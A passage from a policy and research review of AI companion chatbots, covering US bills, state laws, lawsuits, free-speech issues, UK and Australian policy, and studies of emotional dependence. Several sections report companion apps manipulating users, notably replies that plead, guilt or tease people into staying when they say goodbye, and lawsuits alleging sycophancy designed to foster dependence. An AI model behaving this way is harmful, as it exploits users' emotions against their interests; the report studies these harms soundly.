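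Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told MLex (2026) in June that he expected to publish the results in 2027 and wanted to understand the industry before suing companies in it. He plans to use existing law on deception, unfairness and false advertising. He may also be reluctant in principle to regulate feelings. In a 2024 dissent about targeted advertising, which Chow quotes, he argued that regulators "should avoid creating categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses". A rule against emotional dependence arguably creates such a category, unless it targets the company's conduct.

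(The FTC also has a wider investigation under way, which it confirmed in September 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. It appears to be separate from the study of companions.)

### Four bills in the Senate

None of the four leading bills on children and companions had become law by early December 2026. The SAFE KIDS Act, S. 4855, comes closest to banning companies from causing dependence. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff unveiled it in June, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. According to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026), it would prohibit chatbots from mimicking human emotions to isolate children or foster "unhealthy emotional dependence". The word "unhealthy" leaves the same uncertainty as Washington's "inappropriate", and the ban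 might likewise not cover dependence that nobody intended. The bill would also require risk assessments before release and annual independent audits.

The CHAT Act 2.0, which Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted introduced in July, would ban emotionally manipulative or romantic conversations with minors and require usage limits and break reminders, according to News 12 Westchester's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). It would also set separate standards for educational, companion and health chatbots. Those categories could be hard to apply to ChatGPT, which the same teenager may use for both algebra and comfort.

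The GUARD Act would bar all minors from using AI companions, so nobody would have to decide which children were dependent. Senator Josh Hawley introduced the bill in October 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026 (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). MLex reported that committee members acknowledged the bill would struggle to pass.

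A ban like this depends on the definition of a companion, and the committee rewrote it. The original bill covered chatbots "designed to" encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, companionship or therapeutic communication. The version of the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) that the committee reported in May drops the reference to design. It covers any chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and also meets one of these conditions:

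- it persistently responds as if it felt affection for the user or attachment to them;
- it engages in interactions in which the user makes emotional disclosures;
- it has a lasting persona and presents itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.

The condition about disclosures could classify ChatGPT as a companion if it replies with sympathy when a teenager tells it about a break-up. Its provider might then have to choose between making its replies to minors less warm and barring minors from using it.

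The CHATBOT Act (S. 4407), which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April, would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings, and disable rewards and push notifications (Ambrose, 2026). *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, which Ambrose wrote for ITIF, calls the bill flawed but welcomes its emphasis on parents. It also advises legislators not to perpetuate what it calls the "addiction" narrative. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to the bill. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026) calls it a one-size-fits-all mandate. Parental controls also require parents to know what their children are doing, and the French survey that Galissaire reported suggests that many don't.

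The two chambers also disagree about children's online safety more generally. The House passed its own package on 29 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). On 5 August a Senate committee approved four bills on addictive design and AI chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Bills that have not passed both chambers by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, will lapse.

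#### Attempts to override state law

A federal law could also override some of the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a national framework to replace them. The framework was to leave child-safety laws in place.

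Most state rules that touch on dependence protect minors, so such an exception would probably preserve them. It might not cover protections for adults, such as the disclosures that New York's 2025 law requires. In June 2026 MLex reported that efforts to block state AI laws, especially those on chatbots, still faced resistance. The GUARD Act as introduced would have left in place any state law that protected users at least as well as the federal one.

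### Dependence as a design defect

By June 2026, families had filed at least 20 wrongful-death cases over chatbots, according to MLex. The best known is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia filed it in a federal court in Florida in October 2024 over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. She sued the company, its founders and Google, arguing that Character.AI was a defective product, partly because its characters seemed too human and it failed to check users' ages. Setzer had written in his journal that he could not go a day without the character he felt he had fallen in love with.

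Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, partly on the ground that the First Amendment protects its chatbots' output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She held that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it. She wrote that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. That left open whether the Constitution protects such output, though people sometimes describe the decision as a ruling that it does not.

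The distinction between an app and its expressions is hard to apply to dependence. A missing age check is plainly part of the app. A character's declaration of love is an expression, but a plaintiff can also call it a design choice if the company trained its characters to declare love so that users would stay longer.

In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms. Because of the settlement, no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, and other judges do not have to follow it.

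Adam Raine's parents allege dependence more directly. In August 2025 they sued OpenAI in a California state court, alleging that the company designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependency through persistent memory of intimate details, human-like displays of empathy, sycophancy, replies that keep the conversation going, and availability at all hours. In California, a design can be defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or if its risks outweigh its benefits.

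In a case like this, dependence is part of the explanation of the injury, not the injury itself. The parents argue that the design made their son dependent, that this led him to turn away from people who could have helped, and that he died as a result. They do not have to show that his dependence met a clinical threshold, but a jury could reject any step in their argument. OpenAI denies responsibility. It replied that Raine had thought about suicide long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

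The fifteen-year-old who has dropped her friends for a Character.AI character would find it much harder to sue on these grounds, because she has no physical injury and courts are wary of claims for emotional harm alone.

Product liability law also protects adults, whom most new state rules on dependence leave out. In November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits against OpenAI, mostly concerning adult users. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, according to MLex. Ferguson praised that suit but said federal regulators should understand the market before filing their own.

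### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment may be a bigger obstacle to the statutes than to the lawsuits. When a law restricts speech because of its content, courts usually uphold it only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court used this test to strike down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The state had studies linking the games to aggression, but the Court said they did not show that the games caused it. A company that sells AI companions could argue that an AI girlfriend's messages are like a game character's lines, and that a state needs better evidence than California had.

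People have a constitutional right to receive speech, and Conway allowed Character Technologies to assert that right on its users' behalf. A widower who enjoys affectionate messages from his AI companion could therefore object to a law that stopped those messages, even if the software is not a speaker and has no rights of its own.

Another reply is that a chatbot's output expresses nobody's view, since no person decided to tell a particular child that the chatbot missed her. Conway found that the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. But this argument may be too broad, because it would also let a government censor a chatbot's answers about politics. It is also weaker when a person wrote the character's personality.

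The more promising defence is that a law regulates how a product works rather than what it may express. Limits on session length, notifications and memory fit this description well. In September 2025 a federal appeals court left most of California's law on addictive social media feeds in force, but ruled against its requirement to hide like counts from children by default because that requirement singled out particular content.

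New York's 2026 act is probably the state law most vulnerable to a legal challenge, because it forbids chatbots to give minors personal opinions or flatter them. Washington's rule against AI companions acting hurt when a child wants to leave seems easier to defend, because faking distress to keep a customer resembles the deceptive sales tactics that governments have long restricted.

States have more freedom when they protect children. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornographic websites under a more lenient test. But that case concerned sexual material that states were already allowed to keep from minors, so a law restricting affectionate chatbots would need a different legal justification.

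### Australia and the United Kingdom

Australia regulates AI companions mainly by restricting content. Since March 2026, industry codes under its Online Safety Act have required chatbot providers to keep children from sexual material and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, using age assurance where the risk is high. In October 2025, its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, ordered four companion providers, including Character Technologies, to explain how they protect children from such harms. The codes have little effect on a companion that avoids the restricted subjects, even if a child becomes dependent on it.

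British policy is moving towards regulating relationships with AI. The UK's Online Safety Act makes no specific provision for AI companions, but in June 2026 the government announced that it would ban "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s and restrict similar "intimate functionalities" on other chatbots. McStay (2026) points out in *Intimate Functionality* that nobody has yet defined the latter phrase.

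McStay, a professor at Bangor University, thinks the emphasis on romance is a mistake. In a 2025 survey of 1,009 British companion users aged 13 to 18, 78% reported using ChatGPT. Only about 5% gave romance or sex as a reason for using a companion, and the most common reason was getting advice. If officials read "intimate" as sexual, the plan will not help a boy who asks ChatGPT every night whether anyone likes him. To include him, the definition would have to cover emotional support, and McStay expects such a definition to be extremely hard to draft.

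The government's product-safety guidance for schools addresses emotional dependence more directly. According to McStay, it warns against products that present themselves as having feelings or a mind of their own, and against attempts to "cultivate personal relationships" with pupils. It also covers sycophancy and interactions that prolong use. Schools can apply these standards when choosing a product such as an AI maths tutor, but the standards don't govern the apps pupils use outside school.

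McStay suggests that regulators borrow from IEEE 7014.1-2026, an engineering association's voluntary standard on simulated empathy. McStay chaired the group that wrote the standard, which recommends telling users that the system does not feel emotions, repeating this during long sessions, and steering distressed people towards human help. It also recommends detecting early signs of dependency, which is close to the duty that China's regulators dropped from their draft.

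## How many users become dependent, and does using a companion cause it?

Nobody knows how many people are emotionally dependent on a chatbot in the full sense, which includes harm and difficulty cutting down. Published figures range from 0.15% to more than half because researchers have counted different things in different groups. The evidence on causes is somewhat better. In trials lasting a few weeks, daily conversation with a chatbot did little measurable harm to the average adult, though some participants grew attached. Heavier users score higher for dependence, but it is unclear how much of this is because use causes dependence and how much is because dependent or lonely people use chatbots more.

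### How many people are dependent?

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) distinguishes healthy use from patterns such as an exclusive attachment at the expense of someone's relationships, well-being or obligations, which is close to emotional dependence. ChatGPT already had more than 400 million weekly users in February 2025, and 0.15% of 400 million is 600,000 people.

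The estimate could be wrong in either direction. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 1,000 of every million users are dependent, and a detector catches 900 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users. It would flag about 1,900 people, more than half of whom would not be dependent. A detector that relies on messages will also miss a man who never mentions that he has stopped seeing his friends. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially and that later ones might not be comparable.

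Anthropic's 2025 study of its chatbot, Claude, classed 2.9% of conversations as emotional, a category that included relationship advice and personal coaching, and fewer than 0.5% as companionship or roleplay. These figures describe what people use Claude for, but they can't be converted into a number of dependent users, because the study counted conversations and one person can have many.

Most surveys have asked people about their use of AI rather than their dependence on it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults recruited to match the census. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Only 5% had used a purpose-built companion.

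The same adults then talked to an experimental chatbot for a month, and 23% of them showed what Kirk and colleagues call signals of dependency formation. They became sadder when conversations ended, even though they enjoyed the chatbot less. The idea comes from addiction research, which separates wanting from liking. A smoker, for example, may crave cigarettes he no longer enjoys.

The 23% figure describes the direction in which people's ratings moved, so somebody could apparently fall into this group while feeling only slightly sad. It doesn't show that 23% of users became dependent. The average rise in sadness came mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The pattern was only about four percentage points more common among people who had a friendly version of the chatbot than among those who had a cold one, so most of it can't be due to the chatbot's friendliness.

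Estimates of how many people use companion apps for companionship depend heavily on how researchers measure it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. Asked to pick their main reason for using it, 11.8% chose companionship, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "partner" when asked to describe their relationship with their chatbot. Of the 237 people who shared their chats, 93% had at least one conversation that the researchers' classifier labelled as companionship.

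For teenagers, there are only indirect signs of dependence. In Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, about a third had chosen an AI companion over a person for an important or serious conversation, according to De Freitas's research review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). That might be a worrying sign of withdrawal, or it might mean that they once asked a chatbot about something they were too embarrassed to ask a parent.

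| Figure | Group | What qualifies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | ChatGPT users in a given week | Signs of heightened emotional attachment in their messages | OpenAI |
| 4% | British adults | Daily use of AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support | Kirk and colleagues |
| 12% | Adults on Character.AI | Companionship is the main reason for use | Zhang and colleagues (2025) |
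| 23% | British adults after a month with an assigned chatbot | Growing sadness at parting, falling enjoyment | Kirk and colleagues |
| 51% | Adults on Character.AI | Describing the chatbot in terms of companionship | Zhang and colleagues (2025) |
| 63% | Conversations donated by Replika and Character.AI users | At least one of 14 behaviours relevant to overreliance | Nguyen and colleagues |

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from which users are studied. Most people open ChatGPT for help with a task, so attached users are a small fraction of a very large total, whereas people who install a companion app are often looking for company. The threshold for dependence matters just as much. A widower who talks to an AI companion every night but still sees his friends would count as a daily user and might well call the companion a friend, but he shouldn't meet OpenAI's description because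 he hasn't given anything up.

None of these measures requires that a person has tried to cut down and failed. Questionnaires for dependence exist, but the percentage they give depends on the chosen cut-off. Serious attachment appears to be rare among users of general-purpose chatbots and considerably more common among users of companion apps, but the share of either group that is dependent in the full sense is unknown.

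### The four-week trial of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets which treatment, so the groups should otherwise be alike. The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 completed the study. Their average age was 40, and most had never used a companion app.

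The researchers assigned each participant at random to one of three versions of ChatGPT:

- text only;
- a neutral voice with a professional manner;
- an engaging voice that was more expressive and emotionally responsive.

They also assigned each person one of three kinds of conversation. Some received a personal question each day, such as what they were most grateful for. Others received an impersonal topic, such as how historical events shaped technology, and the rest could talk about anything. Combining the versions with the kinds of conversation made nine groups of about 109 people each.

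Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The dependence scale ran from 1 to 5 and covered distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. After the first week the average score was only 1.45, so most participants reported barely any dependence.

By the end of the study, participants were slightly less lonely than at the start, but they also socialised slightly less. Every group used ChatGPT, so the study cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change. The holidays or the time of year could have caused both.

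Among people who spent equal time with the chatbot, those who used either voice scored lower for loneliness, dependence and problematic use than those who typed. People given personal topics were lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent. These differences mostly shrank or disappeared among heavier users. Surprisingly, impersonal conversation was associated with more dependence among heavy users, which suggests that the dependence scale may partly measure reliance on ChatGPT for practical help.

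The most quoted result is that people who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent, with more problematic use and less socialising. These links were statistically significant but small.

This last result is only a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the version and the topic but let participants decide how long to talk. Imagine two women in the same group. One has a busy month and stops after her five minutes, while the other has just separated from her husband and talks for twenty. If the second woman is lonelier and more dependent at the end, the extra fifteen minutes may have contributed, or the separation may explain both her loneliness and the extra time.

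Fang and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by adjusting for people's starting scores. This helps more with loneliness, which they measured before the trial began, than with dependence, which they first measured after a week of use, when some people might already have become dependent. The adjustment also can't account for anything that happened in week two or later.

Controlling for time spent creates a further problem when comparing voice with text. People with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day on average, while those who typed averaged 4.4. Six minutes was therefore typical of the voice group, but a person who typed for that long was unusually keen for the text group. Comparing the two partly undoes the randomisation, and the apparent advantage of voice could come from this difference in enthusiasm.

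"Heavy use" in the trial was also modest. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. The trial can't establish whether the same trend continues, steepens or levels off far above that range, such as for a teenager who spends four hours an evening with a character.

### The heaviest users of ChatGPT

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, looked for such people among ChatGPT's ordinary users. Each day, they added the 1,000 people who had sent the most messages in ChatGPT's voice mode to a group of "power users", which they compared with a random sample of voice-mode users. They used automatic classifiers to search more than three million conversations for emotional signs such as loneliness, affection and seeking support. The two research teams overlap, and several of the researchers worked for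 OpenAI.

Power users showed more of these signs on every classifier, sometimes more than twice as many. But among about 6,000 English-speaking power users, most almost never triggered most of the classifiers. The signs were concentrated in about a tenth of these users, and a few showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would almost completely hide this group.

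The researchers also followed power users over time. The frequency of emotional signs changed little in most users' conversations, though it rose in a small group and fell in another. If heavy use steadily created dependence, these signs should have become more frequent for most users. The result is only weak evidence against that idea, because the study covered about three months and anyone who had become dependent before it began might look stable throughout.

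In a survey of 4,076 users, power users were slightly more likely than other users to call ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality. Most people in both groups did not consider it a friend. The survey appeared as a pop-up that users could ignore, so people with strong feelings about ChatGPT may have been more likely to answer.

The four-week trial recruited 2,539 people, according to Phang and colleagues, and about three in five did not complete it. If people who disliked daily chats dropped out more often, the remaining participants would be more comfortable with the chatbot than a typical person. People who became distressed could also have dropped out, which would bias the results the other way.

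### Trials with a comparison group

To find out whether companions cause dependence, researchers need a comparison group that doesn't use one. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 adults to talk to Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity affected their relationships. Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game group after one and two weeks, but not at the end.

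Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the participants who had used Replika said they were still using it or had continued for a while, compared with 62% of those who had played word games. Companions therefore don't seem especially habit-forming for people who try one because a researcher asks them to.

This result is limited because nobody in the trial had been seeking a companion at the time, and dependence may develop only in people who badly want one. Similarly, a trial that gave wine to 90 randomly chosen adults for three weeks would probably not find much alcoholism. The researchers checked whether participants with poorer mental health or more loneliness reported stronger effects on their social lives and found no difference, but that comparison included only 31 vulnerable people.

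In a five-week trial described by Guingrich and Graziano, Chandra and colleagues measured attachment and dependency separately. They encouraged 89 people to have daily emotional conversations with a general-purpose or companion chatbot, while 60 others used AI and the internet as usual. Attachment rose in the first group, but dependency did not. This is consistent with the two being different things, although five weeks may be too short for attachment to turn into dependency.

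The trial by Kirk and colleagues was much larger. Its 2,028 participants talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered the same questions a month later. The researchers varied how warmly the model behaved and whether people discussed personal matters or politics.

Compared with talking to a cold chatbot, talking to a friendly one for a month had no detectable effect on loneliness, depression, anxiety or general well-being. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but they were no worse off than people who talked to the chatbot only once, so the personal conversations seem to have done neither good nor harm. Yet people grew sadder about parting from the chatbot, and those who had talked to a friendly one were more interested in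 having an AI companion in future.

This looks a little like the early stages of dependence, because wanting increased without any benefit. But the trial did not find the harm that would make it dependence. The researchers suggest that the more likely downside is losing time that people could have spent on something healthier.

### Relief from loneliness

Companions also have benefits, and the best established is a brief reduction in loneliness. Early evidence came mostly from interviews with people who already used companion apps, and who may have been the ones who liked them. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by De Freitas and colleagues, used experiments instead. As De Freitas summarises the results, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger, and more than watching YouTube videos or writing a journal. The main reason seemed to be that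 people felt heard.

The relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up. A person who feels better after each conversation but is just as lonely the next morning has a good reason to come back every night. That could be a sensible habit, like a daily phone call, or it could be how dependence begins. The experiments were too short to show which.

Longer comparisons have had mixed results. In a six-week study, students who used a companion app designed for wellness reported less loneliness and better well-being than those without it, and felt more connected to their university. In another trial, texting a chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen person. De Freitas points out that the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and that the chatbot may not have retained earlier conversations. Even if the result holds, a lonely person may not find a stranger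 willing to text late at night.

De Freitas also cites a survey in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. The survey relied on self-reports and had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these users would have found help elsewhere. It is still a reason for lawmakers to be careful, because if even a few of the reports are accurate, removing companions could lead to deaths.

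### A year with companions, and two weeks without AI

Dependence probably takes longer than a month to develop, and studies of longer use have mostly been observational. In the 2025 survey by Zhang and colleagues, people who used Character.AI mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than other users, especially if they used it intensively or confided in it a lot. Intensive use in general, though, was associated with higher well-being. People with smaller social networks were more likely to want companionship from the app, so companionship users may report lower well-being partly because unhappy, isolated people seek it out.

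The team contacted the participants again about a year later. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that those who had used chatbots intensively tended to continue, and increasingly for companionship. People who were still heavily engaged at the end reported lower well-being and spent less time with others in person. The researchers interpret this as displacement, in which time with the chatbot replaces time with people and well-being declines as a result.

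The data fit that story but don't establish it. After the researchers controlled for starting well-being and later engagement, earlier engagement had no direct link with well-being a year later. The link was indirect, through engagement at the end of the year, which they measured in the same survey as well-being. That was also the only survey in which they asked about time spent with people. The figures would look the same if people became unhappier for another reason, such as friends moving away, and talked to a chatbot more as a result.

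Only 439 of the 1,182 participants returned, mainly because many had left the website that recruited them. The heaviest users at the start were less likely to return than lighter users, so the study lost many of the people most relevant to dependence. The researchers applied a statistical correction for dropout, but it can't reveal what happened to those users.

The follow-up also contains a more reassuring figure. Of those who returned, 108 had given up Character.AI altogether, about a quarter. Using the app for companionship did not make someone significantly more or less likely to stop. Plenty of people evidently leave their companions without a researcher, a doctor or a law telling them to. (The study did not establish how many of the others had tried.)

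Cause and effect may well run in both directions. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes earlier research in which people turned to companions because they were lonely, and continued use then isolated them further. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) combined interviews with an analysis of social media posts. According to the summary in *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), users valued the emotional validation and the chance to practise social situations, but several kinds of distressed language became more common in their posts. This is stronger evidence than a single survey, but people may start using a companion just as their lives are getting worse, which could also explain the distress.

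The most direct way to avoid this problem is to take AI away from people who already use it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues did this with 625 American ChatGPT users between May and July 2026 in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026). They randomly assigned people to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen days, and used a browser extension to block 36 web addresses of AI services.

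People who went two weeks without AI became slightly less lonely than the comparison group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. They also met more people in person. Two weeks after they could use AI again, they were still less lonely, though about three in ten participants did not answer that final survey. Their mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

This is good evidence that using AI can cause a little loneliness, but it isn't evidence about companions. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. The loneliness seems to have come from not needing other people's help. During the two weeks, some participants asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of using ChatGPT. A person can lose contact with others this way without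 feeling affection for the chatbot.

The recruitment also probably excluded anyone who was seriously dependent. To qualify, people had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and someone who can't imagine a day without their companion is unlikely to have volunteered. Among those in the two-week group who completed the main study, 81% abstained completely, so most ordinary users can stop for two weeks if they are paid to.

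### Losing a companion

Companies have also taken companions away without consulting users. In 2023 Luka removed erotic roleplay from Replika, and many users felt that their partner had become cold or turned into someone else. De Freitas describes research that compared Reddit posts from before and after this change with posts about OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o by GPT-5 in August 2025. Both changes made users angrier and sadder, but Replika users reacted more strongly and more often wrote as though their companion had gone completely. On both services, people who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to more often showed signs of poor mental health and longing for the old version.

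In a related survey, Replika users said they would mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, and that they would mourn only a beloved pet more. They also felt closer to their companion than to a close friend. ChatGPT users, by contrast, consistently ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship they were asked about.

People can become sad about losing a chatbot they did not choose. At the end of the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. People who had talked to the chatbot for a month were about twice as likely to say goodbye as those who had talked to it once. Some may have said goodbye out of politeness, but those who said goodbye also reported much more sadness at parting.

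Grief is strong evidence of attachment. De Freitas lists four signs that psychologists use to identify attachment: wanting to stay close to someone, distress at separation, turning to them for comfort, and drawing confidence from them to do other things. Grief over a deleted companion clearly fits the second sign.

None of the four signs, however, involves harm or a failure to cut down, so grief alone can't establish dependence. People who lose a dog may cry for weeks, and nobody concludes that they were dependent on it. The widower would grieve for his companion because it had been good for him. To identify dependence, one would need to know what his life was like before the loss and whether it recovered afterward. If he started sleeping properly and seeing his daughter again after a miserable month, that would suggest he had been dependent, but if he only became lonelier, the companion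 had probably been helping.

Reddit posts are poor evidence on this question, because people who recover have little reason to post about it. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, some users were upset again, but their protests are evidence only of how they felt around that time.

Suddenly losing a companion can harm users who are attached to it, even if they were never dependent. A company that ends a service abruptly may cause users more distress than the companion did. This is a reason to give all of them notice and end the service gradually, which China's rules barely cover.

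### What this means for minors

Most laws on dependence protect children, but the trials enrolled adults. Guingrich and Graziano's participants were aged 18 to 72, and Zhang and colleagues' year-long study also included only adults. The evidence on minors consists of surveys, Reddit posts by people who seem to be teenagers, and a few court cases. This evidence shows that some children form strong bonds with chatbots and that some of those children come to harm, but not how often a companion causes the harm.

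There are good reasons for the gap. An ethics committee would be unlikely to let researchers give companions to lonely fourteen-year-olds to see whether they become dependent. Recruitment websites generally accept only adults, and research with children usually requires their parents' consent, which might exclude teenagers who hide their use.

Results from adults may not apply to younger users. De Freitas suggests that adolescents could be especially vulnerable because their sensitivity to social signals develops before their impulse control. This is plausible, but it is inferred from general psychology rather than from research on chatbots. Among the adults in the four-week ChatGPT trial, older participants were slightly more likely to end up emotionally dependent. This doesn't show that children are safer, since a trend between ages 25 and 65 may not continue down to 13, but it is a reason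 not to assume that risk simply falls with age.

Character.AI created an unplanned test in November 2025, when it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Many teenagers lost their companions at about the same time, for a reason unrelated to how well each was coping. Comparing their sleep, schoolwork and friendships before and after the ban would avoid much of the problem that heavy users differ from light ones. Researchers would need records from before the ban and would have to check who had moved to another app or lied about their age. The company's bankruptcy in October 2026 is a less useful test because adult users may never lose access. Character.AI said in December that the service would keep running under a buyer.

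Researchers could also adapt Zhao and colleagues' method by asking teenagers who already use companions to stop for two weeks. This would be easier to justify than giving companions to teenagers who don't use them, provided that researchers watched for distress and excluded anyone at risk of suicide. The trial could show whether these teenagers are able to stop, and whether those who have dropped their friends would go back to them.

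## Which design features create dependence, and do the required safeguards reduce it?

In experiments, several of the features that lawmakers restrict changed how people behaved or felt. People stay in a conversation longer when a chatbot pleads with or teases them as they say goodbye, and they feel sadder when conversations with a warm chatbot end. Constant agreement makes a chatbot more appealing relative to friends as a source of advice. None of these experiments measured emotional dependence in the full sense. Evidence that the safeguards work is weaker. Reminders that a chatbot is not human may make some people feel worse, studies of China's limits on gaming time have produced conflicting results, and persistent memory made little difference to attachment in a large trial.

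### Pressure at goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave, which gives it a chance to object. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched about 25,700 conversations from three sources for phrases such as "goodbye" and "gtg", and found one in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, depending on the source. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one, and more than half of the longest did, so a companion that objects to goodbyes will do so most often to its heaviest users.

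The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. Two people judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative. They found manipulation in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. The paper's reported average of 37% covers only these five apps. The sixth, Flourish, is a wellness companion run by a public benefit corporation. None of its 200 replies was manipulative, so companies can evidently build a companion that doesn't manipulate users when they leave.

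Only the apps' side of these conversations was real, although the paper's summary calls them "real farewells". Each conversation also started with no history, so the audit can't show how a companion treats someone who has talked to it every night for a year.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion built for the study and then send a goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random and could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the same manipulative replies, or a neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

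| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds in the chat | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user and begs | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

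All five tactics kept people talking after they said they were leaving, but enjoyment did not explain why. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages, since people wrote back to complain. Guilt had no explanatory role, though the researchers note that 15 minutes of conversation may be too short to produce it. In the 250 continued conversations they read, three-quarters of users repeated that they were leaving, and more than 40% replied politely. In another experiment, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen.

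These results are good evidence of manipulation but not of dependence. The effects lasted about a minute, and nobody checked whether the people who lingered came back the next day. Ordinary manners also explain part of the difference, because "one more thing" invites a reply, while a neutral goodbye closes the conversation.

They do suggest that some laws focus on the wrong tactics. Oregon and Washington restrict guilt and shows of hurt when a minor wants to leave. Begging was the least effective tactic in the experiment and one of the most likely to drive customers away, so companies already have a commercial reason to drop it. The hint was the most effective, and people who read it were no more inclined to quit than those who read a neutral reply. Because the hint involves no distress and little guilt, China's ban on obstructing a user's exit by continuing the interaction fits it better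 than the Oregon and Washington rules do.

### A warm manner, and the difference between liking and wanting

Many of the laws restrict chatbots that claim to have feelings or simulate a relationship. Kirk and colleagues tested this kind of behaviour in their month-long trial with British adults. They varied it with a steering vector, a set of numbers that strengthens a trait when added to a model's internal calculations and weakens it when subtracted. Their five settings ran from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions joked, simulated emotion, claimed personal experiences and expressed interest in the user. Steering also stopped participants from overriding their assigned setting by asking the chatbot to behave differently. In simulated tests of such requests, the steered model hardly changed, while chatbots given only written instructions changed a great deal.

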